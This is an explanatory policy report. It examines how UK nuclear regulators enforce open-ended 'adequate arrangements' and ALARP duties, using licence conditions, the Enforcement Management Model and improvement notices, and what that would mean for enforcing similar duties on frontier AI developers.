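# Enforcing open-ended safety duties against large AI developers: lessons from UK nuclear regulation

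## What an adequacy duty is and where AI law uses one

An adequacy duty is a legal duty to have arrangements that are "adequate", "reasonable" or "appropriate", which leaves someone to judge what those words require in a given case. Britain regulates nuclear safety largely through such duties. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to write similar ones for AI developers, including frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models.

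A duty like this means the legislature doesn't have to decide in advance what counts as safe enough. Someone still has to decide that later for a particular company, which may disagree and have the money to challenge the decision in court. British nuclear regulation is useful for studying this problem because one regulator has worked with such duties for years and has published a lot about how it applies them.

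### The nuclear site licence

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) regulates nuclear sites in Great Britain. Parliament established it through the Energy Act 2013, and it took over from its predecessor in 2014. Its main instrument for safety is the nuclear site licence. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may use a site to install or operate a reactor, or most other kinds of nuclear plant, without one. ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) explains that each licence goes to a named company for a defined site. The licence lasts indefinitely, but the holder cannot transfer it, so a new operator has to apply for its own. The holder, called the licensee, is responsible for safety on the site. Licensees include EDF Energy at its power stations, Sellafield Ltd, and GE Healthcare at its plant in Amersham.

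The 1965 Act obliges ONR to attach to each licence whatever conditions it considers necessary or desirable for safety, and allows ONR to vary or revoke them at any time. Licences typically carry the same 36 standard conditions, which range from marking the site boundary to decommissioning. ONR describes most of them as "non-prescriptive and goal-setting".

The licence conditions in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) show how little the text of an adequacy duty can specify. Condition 10 requires the licensee to "make and implement adequate arrangements for suitable training" for everyone on site with responsibility for operations that may affect safety. Condition 11 uses the same wording for "dealing with any accident or emergency arising on the site", and Condition 14 uses it for producing and assessing safety cases, the documents in which a licensee justifies the safety of its plant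 from design through to decommissioning. Condition 1 defines terms such as "commissioning", "experiment" and "modification", but not "adequate".

The licensee must both make and implement adequate arrangements, so it breaches the duty if its staff ignore an excellent training manual or faithfully follow a poor one.

In conditions 10, 11 and 14, the paragraph after the duty lets ONR require the licensee to submit any part of its arrangements for approval. The licensee may not then change an approved part without ONR's agreement. This is one of six kinds of power in the licence that let ONR turn a general goal into a specific requirement for one site. An AI statute that copied only the first sentence of a licence condition would include the vaguest part and leave out the powers that can make it specific.

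### Goals, prescriptions and "reasonably practicable"

A goal-setting rule states the result a company must achieve and lets the company choose the method. A prescriptive rule fixes the method or sets a definite quantity. Condition 13, which covers the nuclear safety committee that advises each licensee, contains one of each.

The licensee must appoint at least seven members, and at least five must attend every meeting, including one who is independent of the licensee's operation. This requirement is prescriptive, and an inspector can check it by counting. A later paragraph sets a goal by requiring that the members' qualifications and experience, "taken as a whole", enable the committee to advise the licensee "authoritatively". A committee of seven accountants, one of them from outside the company, would meet the first requirement but not the second. To show this, however, an inspector has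 to judge what a nuclear safety committee needs to know, and the licensee can disagree.

The best-known goal British safety law sets for companies is to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". The phrase comes from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which applies it to protecting employees and anyone else a business might harm. Practitioners more often speak of risks being "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, treats the two terms as interchangeable except in formal legal drafting (*ALARP "at a glance"*).

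A company must keep reducing a risk until the money, time or trouble required by the next available measure would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction. The Court of Appeal gave this reading in 1949 in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, where Lord Justice Asquith described weighing the risk against the sacrifice needed to reduce it. The test favours safety because the company must take a measure even when the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the benefit, and because the company has to show that the disproportion is gross before it is excused.

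ONR distinguishes "adequate" from "reasonably practicable". According to *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, an ONR guide for its inspectors, cost is weighed against risk only under duties that use the second phrase. The terms are still connected, because Condition 23 requires an adequate safety case and ONR expects such a case to demonstrate that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. "Adequate", which is undefined, therefore takes some of its meaning from a phrase that the courts have interpreted. A newly written AI duty would not have that help at the start.

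### Why legislators leave the wording open

One reason is that technology changes. A rule that specifies a method goes out of date when the method does. The same 36 conditions can apply to a site from first concrete to final clean-up, and to a fuel factory as well as a small modular reactor. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reasoned similarly in its report on AI safety and security, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), concluding that regulation "will need to become more flexible to keep pace with technological change".

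The other reason is that the company knows more than the regulator. A licensee runs its plant every day, whereas ONR inspects the licensee's arrangements on a sampling basis, according to its enforcement policy statement (ONR, 2020). It makes sense for the party with more information to find a safe method and remain responsible for whether it works. The gap is probably wider in frontier AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, relies on voluntary cooperation, which guarantees neither access to a model before release nor disclosure of incidents. Officials may therefore not see a model until the public does, which would make it hard for them to write detailed rules for training it.

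Legislators do not always rely on open-ended duties alone, even for nuclear material. The rules for transporting radioactive material mix prescriptive duties with open ones, which ONR attributes to the need for consistent standards across borders. Unlike licensed reactors, AI models can cross borders, and they do so more easily than nuclear fuel, so there is at least an argument that some AI duties should look more like the transport rules.

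The most obvious drawback of open wording is that a company cannot tell from the statute what it has to do. ONR tries to fill this gap with relevant good practice, meaning established methods that it normally expects companies to follow. But its guide to ALARP says that relevant good practice is a policy concept with no legal basis, and that companies may choose another approach if it meets the legal duty. The guide also says the concept is less helpful "for novel or unusual circumstances", and novel circumstances are close to the norm in frontier AI.

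The other drawback is that the duty relies on discretion. An inspector initially judges whether arrangements are adequate. ONR undertakes to be consistent but adds that consistency "does not mean uniformity", and it accepts that the courts ultimately determine what is reasonably practicable in a particular case. This gives a cooperative company flexibility, but a hostile one can dispute every judgement.

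The central phrase of British safety law is still open to argument, though companies and inspectors have managed to work with it for decades. In 2011, more than sixty years after *Edwards*, a judgment in the UK's highest court called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". The law firm Burges Salmon quotes that remark in its account of a later review, which recommended legislation to replace the test with a broader question of what is proportionate. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported an assessment by the Centre for British Progress that some government clarifications of how nuclear regulation defines risk were more than 90 days overdue.

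### Open wording in AI law

Not every AI safety law contains an adequacy duty. Much American legislation on frontier AI consists mainly of duties to publish. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as requiring frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and publicly disclose how they assess and mitigate risk. It describes the requirements of New York's RAISE Act, as finalized after late changes, as similar. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* groups the transparency measures of Illinois SB 315 with those of the other two laws.

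The table covers wording that binds AI developers, together with wording that a legislature at least meant to bind them.

| Law | What it requires of the developer | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | For general-purpose models with systemic risk: assess and mitigate that risk, and ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" | Adequacy duty |
| Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024 | Use "reasonable care" to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination | Adequacy duty |
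| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, keep to it, and disclose risk assessments and mitigation | Duty to publish, with a duty to follow one's own published text |
| New York RAISE Act, as enacted | Requirements similar to those of SB 53 | Duty to publish |
| Illinois SB 315 | Transparency measures comparable to those of SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Duty to publish |

Article 55 most closely resembles a nuclear licence condition. It uses the word "adequate", but only for cybersecurity. The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk has no such qualifier, which leaves open how much mitigation is enough. Colorado's wording also creates a true adequacy duty, but it covers discrimination by systems that help to decide matters such as employment or lending, not the catastrophic risks that dominate debate about frontier models.

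SB 53 is harder to classify. It regulates conduct, because a developer that publishes a framework and then ignores it has broken the law. It requires a company to make, publish and implement arrangements but, unlike the licence formula, does not require them to be adequate. A developer could therefore comply by publishing an undemanding framework and following it to the letter. The regulator's task is also easier, since it can compare the company's conduct with the company's own document, whereas under Article 55 it has to show that the company fell short of a standard the statute does not spell out.

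For this reason, successful enforcement of SB 53 would be little evidence that adequacy duties work. In American courts, a company that must publish something can also object that the state is compelling it to speak, whereas the natural objection to an adequacy duty is that nobody could have known what it required.

### The position in the UK

As of December 2026, the UK has no frontier AI statute. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said the country lacks a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and listed ten gaps, including the lack of a definition of acceptable harm and of any power to halt a deployment. The committee proposed, among other measures, a statutory duty requiring AI developers to prevent harm. This would be an almost purely goal-setting rule, and its goal would be uncertain without a definition of acceptable harm.

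Ministers intend to seek international agreement on safeguards through the UK's G20 presidency in 2027 before introducing dedicated legislation at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

The government has meanwhile sought narrower powers by tabling an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October 2026. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece critical of the clause, describes broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require developers to test their own models, with sanctions for refusal. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and an industry consultation are to follow, so much of the detail would come later. Even on Smith's reading,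 this is a cybersecurity power that covers some AI developers as suppliers to critical services, and it is far less extensive than a nuclear licence with 36 conditions.

A British regulator with an adequacy duty for AI would also face companies quite unlike those ONR regulates. A nuclear licensee has a fixed site in Great Britain and cannot lawfully operate there without its licence. Most of the leading AI developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, and none needs a British licence to train a model. Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, has already sued to block a much lighter duty, a California law that requires only high-level summaries of training data. Transformer reports that xAI argued, among other things, that the law was "unconstitutionally vague". A company that makes this argument about summarising its data would probably make it about a duty to be adequately safe.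 Can a regulator enforce such a duty against a company that contests it?

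## How an inspector decides that arrangements are inadequate

Before ONR can enforce an adequacy duty, an inspector must conclude that a particular company has fallen short of it and be able to explain why. ONR's *Enforcement Management Model (EMM)*, a guide of about fifty pages whose current edition is from December 2025, sets out the method. The inspector works out a risk level, picks a benchmark, reads off a baseline level of enforcement, adjusts it for the company's record and wider considerations, and writes up a recommendation. ONR stresses that the EMM supports judgement and does not replace it.

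Two situations fall outside the EMM. If an activity threatens serious personal injury, the inspector has it stopped and does the analysis later. If a company wants permission for something new, ONR applies separate guidance, reasoning that a plan nobody has carried out hasn't yet exposed anyone to risk. Much of the argument about frontier AI is over whether a company should train or release a model. A regulator that borrowed only the EMM would have no method for judging such proposals.

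### The risk level

The inspector judges how bad the harm is or could be, and how good the controls against it are. Together, these two judgements give one of four risk levels.

| Consequence | Controls acceptable | Controls weakened | Controls absent or inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | Nominal | Substantial | Extreme |
| Significant | Nominal | Moderate | Substantial |
| Minor | Nominal | Nominal | Moderate |

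ONR's examples of serious consequences, the top level, include a death, a whole-body radiation dose above 100 millisieverts, and a security weakness that makes an attack significantly more likely to succeed. Deaths beyond the first do not affect the rating. A radiation exposure above three-tenths of a legal dose limit is a significant consequence, and operating below minimum staffing for a time is a minor one. Inspectors rate controls as acceptable when harm is remote, weakened when it is possible, and absent or inadequate when the company has not put key controls in place and harm is probable.

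Definitions like these depend on readers interpreting them sensibly. ONR lists an injury that could keep someone off normal work for more than three days as a significant consequence, and one that keeps someone off for more than seven days as minor. An experienced inspector will recognise this as a drafting slip, but a company's barrister could exploit it. Rare catastrophes are a more serious problem. A meltdown is a remote prospect at any reactor with even moderately good controls, so a literal reader could argue that the controls against it are always acceptable and the risk level always nominal.

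Security inspectors avoid this difficulty by not considering how likely an attack is. The government requires the nuclear industry to treat a physical or cyber attack as certain, and inspectors measure a site's defences against a set of postulated threats called the Design Basis Threat. According to ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), they do this because an intelligent adversary plans its actions, so numerical estimates do not work as they do for many safety risks.

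### The benchmark and the baseline

The inspector then identifies the standard the company should have met. ONR sorts standards by how much choice they leave the company. A defined standard leaves none. For example, Condition 13 requires a nuclear safety committee to have at least seven members. An established standard makes the outcome clear but lets the company choose the method. An interpretive standard consists of examples of what a company might do, usually unpublished and drawn from common practice in the industry. ONR tells inspectors to look in established standards for what "adequate arrangements" should contain.

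Risk level and benchmark together give the baseline, the lowest level of enforcement that ONR thinks will secure compliance.

| Risk level | Defined standard | Established standard | Interpretive standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Notice, direction or licence power | Notice, direction or licence power | Notice, direction or licence power |
| Substantial | Notice, direction or licence power | Enforcement letter | Enforcement letter |
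| Moderate | Enforcement letter | Advice | Advice |
| Nominal | Advice | No action | No action |

ONR's own enforcement scale sets a weaker response when a duty is worded openly. When the risk is substantial, a company that breaks a measurable rule faces a notice or something equally binding, while a company whose arrangements are not "adequate" gets a letter, and ignoring a letter is not in itself an offence. ONR reasons that a company deserves firmer treatment for missing a well-known standard than for misjudging a vague one. The difference in response disappears only when the risk is extreme, although even then ONR flags prosecution for consideration only where the standard is defined or established.

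Some duties, such as the duty to report incidents, do not control a risk directly. For these, ONR judges whether compliance is absent, inadequate or has only minor gaps, instead of using a risk level. Its examples are the closest it comes to defining "inadequate". For the emergency arrangements that Condition 11 requires, compliance is absent if the licensee has none or if they are entirely inappropriate. It is inadequate if, in a number of areas, they fail to address the more significant emergency scenarios. Small shortfalls in their scope are minor gaps. Under an established standard, absent compliance leads to a notice or the use of a licence power, inadequate compliance to a letter, and minor gaps to advice. The inspector still has to decide which scenarios are more significant.

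### What fills the word "adequate"

Inspectors judge what counts as "adequate" mostly from documents outside the licence. In its guide on reducing risk, ONR ranks sources of relevant good practice by the weight they would probably carry in court. Approved codes of practice rank highest because statute gives them special status, and a company that departs from one must show that its own method is at least as good. Published regulatory guidance comes next, followed by other written sources such as international standards, and then by unwritten but well-established industry practice. ONR distinguishes good practice from best practice, which goes beyond what the law requires and which inspectors should not normally ask for.

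Inspectors use ONR's own Safety Assessment Principles to judge safety cases. Under the Principles, for example, avoiding a hazard is better than containing it, and passive protection is better than systems that have to switch on. The Principles also include nine numerical risk targets. But ONR says in its enforcement policy that they "are not legal requirements" and do not apply in every situation.

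Proving that a company departed from a Principle therefore does not prove that it broke the law. The inspector must also argue that the departure left the arrangements inadequate, or left a risk that the company could reasonably have reduced further. The company can answer that it reached the same level of safety another way. If the dispute reaches court, ONR expects its view of good practice to be persuasive but not binding, and accepts that the ruling would in effect define good practice for those circumstances.

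ONR appears to have become more careful about the legal status it gives the Principles. ONR's *Enforcement* (2024), an earlier edition of the EMM, gave them "the legal authority of an established standard". The current edition drops that phrase and lists them among the sources of established standards. The older wording would have been hard to defend alongside an enforcement policy that denied the Principles any legal force.

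ONR can also rewrite the Principles while the statutory duty stays the same. In a consultation that opened in July, ONR (2026) proposed a fivefold increase, from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts, in the yearly radiation dose to someone off site below which inspectors normally stop pressing for improvements. Ministers had already called the lower figure overly conservative in the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), given that the average person in the UK receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. ONR plans to publish the final text by the end of 2026. The change may well be sensible, but because the legal duty would stay the same, a company in dispute with ONR could use the change to argue that the law never required the old figure.

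Inspectors also use the company's own documents as benchmarks. They check that a licensee's written arrangements are clear and cover the main safety objectives. In security, the company's text carries more weight because regulations require nuclear sites to follow a security plan that ONR has approved. The 2024 edition therefore classed the plan as a defined standard, the firmest kind. A document the company wrote can become the hardest benchmark to dispute if a regulator has approved it and the law requires the company to follow it.

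The UK government expects companies to take on more of the work of identifying relevant good practice, including from other high-hazard industries, and wants regulators' guidance to be "a flexible tool, not a checklist". Wangmo reports that ONR has since published a policy on how inspectors use good practice in their judgements. Leaving companies to find good practice fits a goal-setting system, but gives an inspector less official text to point to when a company disagrees.

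### When good practice runs out

Where good practice clearly covers a situation, ONR generally doesn't expect anyone to compare costs and benefits. The UK government's *Ways of working*, a set of principles for the nuclear industry, likewise treats applying established practice and standards as the usual way to meet the duty. But when a company faces a novel risk, a duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable requires it to apply the gross disproportion test to each further measure.

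A calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would do £500 million of harm. The expected loss is £50,000 a year, or £1 million over 20 years if future losses are not discounted. A safety measure that removes 90% of the risk is worth £0.9 million. Because the disproportion must be gross, the company has to pay more than that:

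- At a disproportion factor of 3, it must buy the measure at any price up to £2.7 million.
- At a factor of 10, it must buy the measure at any price up to £9 million.

Whether a measure costing £5 million is compulsory therefore depends on which of the two factors is used. The factors have little formal basis. John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested them in evidence to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station in the 1980s. He proposed up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public and around 10 for higher ones. ONR still takes 10 as its starting point for high risks, and acknowledges that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on how to decide when a cost is grossly disproportionate. In March 2026 the UK government promised to define the term in legislation and said it aimed to settle any changes by the end of the year.

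According to ONR's guide, a cost-benefit analysis is never enough by itself, and a company should not use one to reject good practice unless its alternative is at least as safe. The company may count lost profit as a cost, for example from shutting a power station to fit the new equipment, but not costs that fall outside its own undertaking. Its ability to afford the measure is irrelevant, so rich and struggling companies face the same standard.

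### Adjusting the baseline and recording the decision

Before deciding on enforcement, inspectors consider what ONR calls dutyholder factors, which can raise the baseline level of enforcement but not lower it. A dutyholder is anyone on whom the law places a duty. The factors include actual harm, past inspections and incidents, earlier enforcement, deliberate avoidance of legal minimums for commercial gain, and how far the inspector trusts the company to put things right.

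Strategic factors can raise or lower the level of enforcement, even below the baseline. These factors include vulnerable groups, the effect on other companies, consistency with other regulators and whether the action will secure lasting compliance. Inspectors also consider the public interest, which ONR admits is difficult to assess. ONR suggests asking what a reasonable person would expect of the regulator, and whether the inspector could justify the decision at a public inquiry.

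None of this affects whether the company has broken the law. ONR decides that separately, before it considers the other factors, and makes the separation clear in its records. It also excludes wider national considerations such as "keeping the lights on", because it has neither the legal authority nor the knowledge to weigh them. The UK government plans to change this by legislating so that ONR can consider national security, climate and economic growth when it carries out its functions.

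The inspector sets out the reasoning in an Enforcement Decision Record, which is compulsory whenever an enforcement letter or stronger action is a realistic possibility. A more senior inspector, the Head of Regulation, then reviews it. If the Head of Regulation departs from the recommendation or goes below the baseline, they must justify this in the record, and another senior specialist independently checks the justification. This process makes it hard to treat a company leniently without explanation, and it gives ONR a record to rely on if someone challenges the decision.

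In a 2024 ONR stakeholder survey with 150 responses, 75% thought its enforcement actions were proportionate to the breaches. But ONR ran the survey itself, in an industry that needs its permission to operate, so the figure is weak evidence of how a company that wanted to contest an enforcement action would respond.

### The same method applied to a frontier developer

Suppose Parliament required frontier developers to have adequate arrangements to stop their models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. An inspector finds that a developer cut short its safeguard tests to meet a launch date, but nobody has been hurt.

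The consequence level looks easy to establish, because potential harm counts and one death is enough. The inspector need not decide whether AI could kill millions. The developer would probably argue that its model has not created the risk at all, because it adds nothing to what a determined person could find elsewhere.

Most of the dispute would be about whether the controls are only weakened or are inadequate. Weakened controls make the risk substantial and the baseline a letter, but if the controls are inadequate, the risk is extreme and the baseline is a notice or equivalent power, even if the benchmark is soft. The developer will say that it has other safeguards and that harm is remote, and the inspector will reply that nobody can call harm remote when the tests that might have shown it were never finished. AI has no long accident record that could settle the matter.

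The cost calculation would not settle it either. With the other numbers in the earlier illustration unchanged and a disproportion factor of 10, the most a company must spend depends on the yearly probability as follows:

| Yearly chance of the accident | Most the company must pay |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | £90 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | £9 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | £90,000 |

People who work on AI risk disagree by at least this much about the chance of a catastrophe, which matters far more than whether the factor should be 3 or 10. Lost profit could also make the cost side very large, because a few weeks' delay to a major model may cost more than the safeguard itself. But a developer could not count damage to national competitiveness, or the danger that a less careful rival would get ahead, since those lie outside its own undertaking.

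ONR usually deals with uncertainty by expecting companies to use assumptions that err on the side of safety, but it warns that an overly pessimistic analysis of severe accidents can wrongly suggest that no further measure is worth taking. Nuclear security offers a better model for deliberate misuse of AI. The government could specify the attackers a developer must be able to resist, and an inspector could then test the safeguards against them without estimating how often such attackers appear. This would not work as well for loss of control, where a model acts against its developer's instructions, because experts disagree about what such a model could do or would attempt.

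The dutyholder factors would give a new regulator little help at first, since it would have no inspection history to draw on. Cutting tests to meet a launch date looks like seeking commercial advantage, but ONR's factor refers to avoiding minimum legal requirements, and here the parties disagree about what the minimum is. A regulator would also be unwise to treat a lawsuit as a reason to distrust a company, because the company could accuse it of retaliating. Strategic factors would bring in arguments about growth and national security on a scale ONR rarely meets. An AI regulator could, however, copy the decision record almost unchanged.

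### What could serve as a benchmark for AI in 2026

The closest AI equivalent to a licensee's own arrangements is a developer's published safety framework. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all identify capabilities that could make a model dangerous and link them to extra safeguards. The companies disagree about which capabilities to include. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks, and in September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own. If an inspector accused a developer of neglecting manipulation, the inspector could cite Google DeepMind's framework as evidence of good practice, and the developer could cite OpenAI's in its defence.

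OpenAI's 2025 revision allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under ONR's approach, by contrast, a competitor's carelessness is not a factor in weighing risk against cost.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document published in July 2025, is closer to a common standard. Under its safety and security chapter, companies decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, evaluate their models and report serious incidents. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The code still leaves much of the decision about acceptable risk to the companies that sign it.

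Evaluation standards are less developed. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI but not how dangerous a model may be. The UK AI Security Institute's open-source tool Inspect gives testers a common way to run evaluations but doesn't set a pass mark. On ONR's scale, parts of the EU code might count as an established standard, and most of the rest would be interpretive.

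This is arguably enough to enforce on. Where good practice is not clearly established, ONR's view is that the law effectively requires the company itself to work out how significant the risks are and what it needs to do about them. On that view, a developer that could not explain why its safeguards were sufficient would be open to enforcement even if no one had written a standard. Extreme risks justify a notice even under an interpretive standard. A regulator could also hold a developer to its own framework, much as ONR holds a site to its approved security plan, and could borrow standards from older fields. Protecting a model's weights from theft, for example, is largely a cybersecurity problem.

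An AI regulator might find it harder than a nuclear regulator to show that arrangements are inadequate. British law makes the company show that a further measure was not reasonably practicable, but a duty that only requires arrangements to be "adequate" would probably leave the regulator to prove that they were not. A developer can also rewrite its own framework, unless the law stops it from changing the approved version, as a nuclear licence can. Inspectors normally ask for good practice, not best practice, so other developers would not have to match the safeguards of the most careful one. If several leading developers relaxed their testing in the same year, common practice would become less strict. The regulator could refuse to recognise the lower standard as good practice, but until a court agreed, it would be relying mainly on its own opinion.

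These objections matter a great deal when a company has hundreds of pages of arrangements that an inspector considers too weak, which is mostly the case for the developers with the most money to spend on litigation. They matter less when a company has no serious arrangements, because an inspector can show that something is missing without an agreed standard.

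## Choosing between advice, notices, specifications, directions and prosecution

After an inspector finds a shortfall, ONR has to decide how to respond. Its enforcement policy states that its powers have no hierarchy, although the decision model plainly treats a notice as a more severe response than a letter. When a duty is vaguely worded, the timing of a response matters at least as much as its severity, because ONR can use some tools to tell a company what the duty requires before anyone can punish it for falling short. If ONR prosecutes without first using one of these tools, the court has to work out after the event what the duty meant.

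### Advice, letters and closer attention

An inspector can give advice on the spot or in writing. Under ONR's policy, the inspector explains what the company should do to comply and why, and on request confirms this in writing, separating legal requirements from suggestions about best practice. An enforcement letter is more formal and records a shortfall and asks the company to fix it, usually by a set date. No statute sets a test for either. Ignoring a letter is not an offence, but ONR can produce letters and written advice in court as evidence that the company knew about the problem.

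ONR sends far more letters than notices. In 2024/25 it sent 33 letters and issued nine improvement notices and one security direction, according to its *Chief Nuclear Inspector's annual report on Great Britain's nuclear industry* (2025). Even a breach of the licence, which is a criminal offence, can end in a letter. After an event at Hartlepool power station, ONR concluded that EDF had breached its licence conditions and sent a letter demanding a detailed plan of improvements by 30 June 2024.

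ONR also opened a "regulatory issue" on Hartlepool, a formal record of a shortfall and the actions needed to fix it. Issues are graded from Level 1, the most serious, to Level 4. They have no legal force of their own, but they suit problems that are hard to describe in a legal order. At Devonport Royal Dockyard, ONR used a Level 1 issue to press for better leadership and decision-making, closed it in 2024/25, and opened a Level 2 issue on governance and internal challenge. But issues can stay open for a long time. At Dounreay, ONR closed what it called a longstanding issue over the lack of the achievable decommissioning plan required by Condition 35 of the licence (ONR, 2025).

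ONR also sets an attention level for each site, which can be routine, enhanced or significantly enhanced. It sometimes sets a separate level for a subject such as cyber security. A higher level brings more oversight, which costs both ONR and the licensee money. Hartlepool entered 2025/26 at the enhanced level. ONR moved it to significantly enhanced attention after a long outage of both reactors slowed its improvement plan and its record of reportable events worsened, according to ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26*. Devonport returned to routine attention in the same year.

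None of this would force a determined opponent to do anything. It probably works in the nuclear industry because a licensee expects to deal with ONR for decades and will soon need its permission for something else.

### The six licence powers

The licence gives ONR six powers, which the Chief Nuclear Inspector delegates to suitable inspectors. Inspectors exercise these powers through documents called licence instruments, which either permit an activity or require action (ONR, 2025).

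| Power | Effect | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The licensee may not begin a particular activity until ONR agrees | Restarting a reactor after a periodic shutdown |
| Approval | The licensee may not change an approved arrangement without ONR's agreement | Fixing part of a maintenance schedule |
| Agreement | The licensee may go ahead with something it has proposed | Extending the time between maintenance shutdowns |
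| Notification | The licensee must send ONR the information it asks for | Submitting a safety case |
| Specification | The licensee must do something particular under a general condition | Keeping additional records |
| Direction | The licensee must take a stated action or stop an activity | Shutting down a plant |

ONR can use these powers without first showing that the licensee has broken the law. It must meet whatever test the relevant condition sets, and the law also requires it, like other public bodies, to act reasonably. A licensee that ignores an instrument breaches the condition under which ONR issued it, which is an offence.

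Condition 25, on operational records, shows how a specification works. It requires the licensee to keep adequate records of how it operates, inspects and maintains plant that matters for safety, and to record any additional particulars that ONR specifies. Suppose ONR thinks a site should log a tank's temperature every hour. If ONR prosecuted for inadequate records without specifying this, the licensee could argue that daily readings were adequate, and it might win. If ONR first specifies hourly readings, it can later prove a breach by pointing to gaps in the log.

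The licensee can still object, but it now has to argue that ONR was wrong to ask for hourly readings, and it can do so before it has committed any offence. Under ONR's inspection guidance for Condition 25, inspectors should check that a licensee's procedures allow for specifications and name the person who will act on them.

A direction does the same for urgent matters. Condition 31 lets ONR direct a licensee to shut down any plant, operation or process within a stated period, and the licensee then needs ONR's consent to start it again. Even if the licensee thinks its safety case was adequate, the direction makes clear what it has to do.

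Consent is particularly useful when a risk is new. The graphite cores of Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors crack and lose weight with age, and nobody can replace them. No other country has reactors of this type, so there is little good practice to apply and EDF has to build its safety cases from first principles. When cracking at Hunterston B progressed faster than predicted in 2018, ONR found significant shortfalls in EDF's case, which EDF had to address while the reactors stood idle. EDF had to persuade ONR and bear the cost of the delay, and ONR did not have to prove that anything was inadequate.

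### Notices and security directions

An inspector who believes that a company is breaking the law, or has broken it and is likely to do so again, can serve an improvement notice. The notice must identify the breach, give reasons and set a deadline. Before serving it, the inspector should discuss it with the company to clear up misunderstandings. The company can appeal to an employment tribunal. If it fails to comply with the notice, it commits an offence, even if it could have argued about the original duty.

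To serve a prohibition notice, an inspector must believe that an activity involves, or will involve, a risk of serious personal injury, but need not identify any breach of the law. The notice explains why the activity has to stop, and it can take effect at once. ONR served three at the Hinkley Point C construction site on 18 November 2022. ONR's *Hinkley Point C Enforcement Notices* (2026) shows that legal proceedings were still preventing the release of further details in March 2026.

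For security, ONR can issue a direction under the Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003 that sets out what a company must do to comply, and disobeying it is an offence. In 2024/25, ONR closed a direction on EDF's cyber security after significant improvements, but kept the company at the highest attention level for cyber security.

ONR can extend the deadline for complying with a notice. Sellafield Ltd received a notice in July 2024 over workers' exposure to nickel nitrate, a hazardous chemical. After the company ran into technical difficulties, ONR extended the deadline to 30 September 2025, citing the progress already made (ONR, 2025).

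ONR does not always use its strongest powers. In 2024 workers damaged an explosive component at AWE Aldermaston, where Britain makes and maintains nuclear warheads, after a series of earlier events had challenged safety controls. ONR served an improvement notice. It believed it could also stop or limit the work, but decided that this would be disproportionate, partly because the work was critical to national security. That decision is hard to reconcile with ONR's general position that it has no authority to weigh wider national considerations. It also suggests that a regulator might show similar restraint towards an AI developer whose models the armed forces depend on.

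### One notice in detail

On 23 December 2023 a valve controlling superheated steam failed at Heysham 1 power station while EDF was returning Reactor 1 to service. Nobody was hurt, and ONR's *Steam leak at Heysham 1 leads to EDF improvement notice* (2024) reported no risk to nuclear safety, but someone near the valve could have been seriously injured. EDF shut down three other reactors because of the failure, one at Heysham and two at Hartlepool (ONR, 2024).

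A month after the leak, an inspector served notice ONR-IN-23-004. The text of ONR's *Improvement Notice* (2024) follows the statutory test closely.

| Part of the notice | What it contains | Its purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Powers | Schedule 8 of the Energy Act 2013; sections 21, 23 and 24 of the Health and Safety at Work Act | Establishes the inspector's authority |
| Recipient | EDF Energy Nuclear Generation Limited, "as an employer" | Fixes who must act, and in what capacity |
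| Opinion | EDF has broken the law in circumstances that make a continued or repeated breach likely | Meets the legal test |
| Provisions | Regulation 12 of the Pressure Systems Safety Regulations 2000; section 2(1) of the 1974 Act | Identifies the duties |
| Reasons | EDF did not adequately consider the manufacturer's instructions or the risks of failure and deterioration | Connects the facts to the duties |
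| Deadline | 30 April 2024, 14 weeks after service | Fixes when non-compliance becomes an offence |
| Notes | Penalties of up to two years in prison or an unlimited fine; how to seek more time or appeal | Warns the company |

The notice treats EDF as an employer, not as a licensee, and cites no licence condition. The inspector first finds a breach of Regulation 12, which requires a pressure system to be "properly maintained in good repair, so as to prevent danger", with no allowance for what is reasonably practicable. The inspector then reasons that EDF has "as a result" also failed in its much broader, open-ended duty to protect employees so far as is reasonably practicable.

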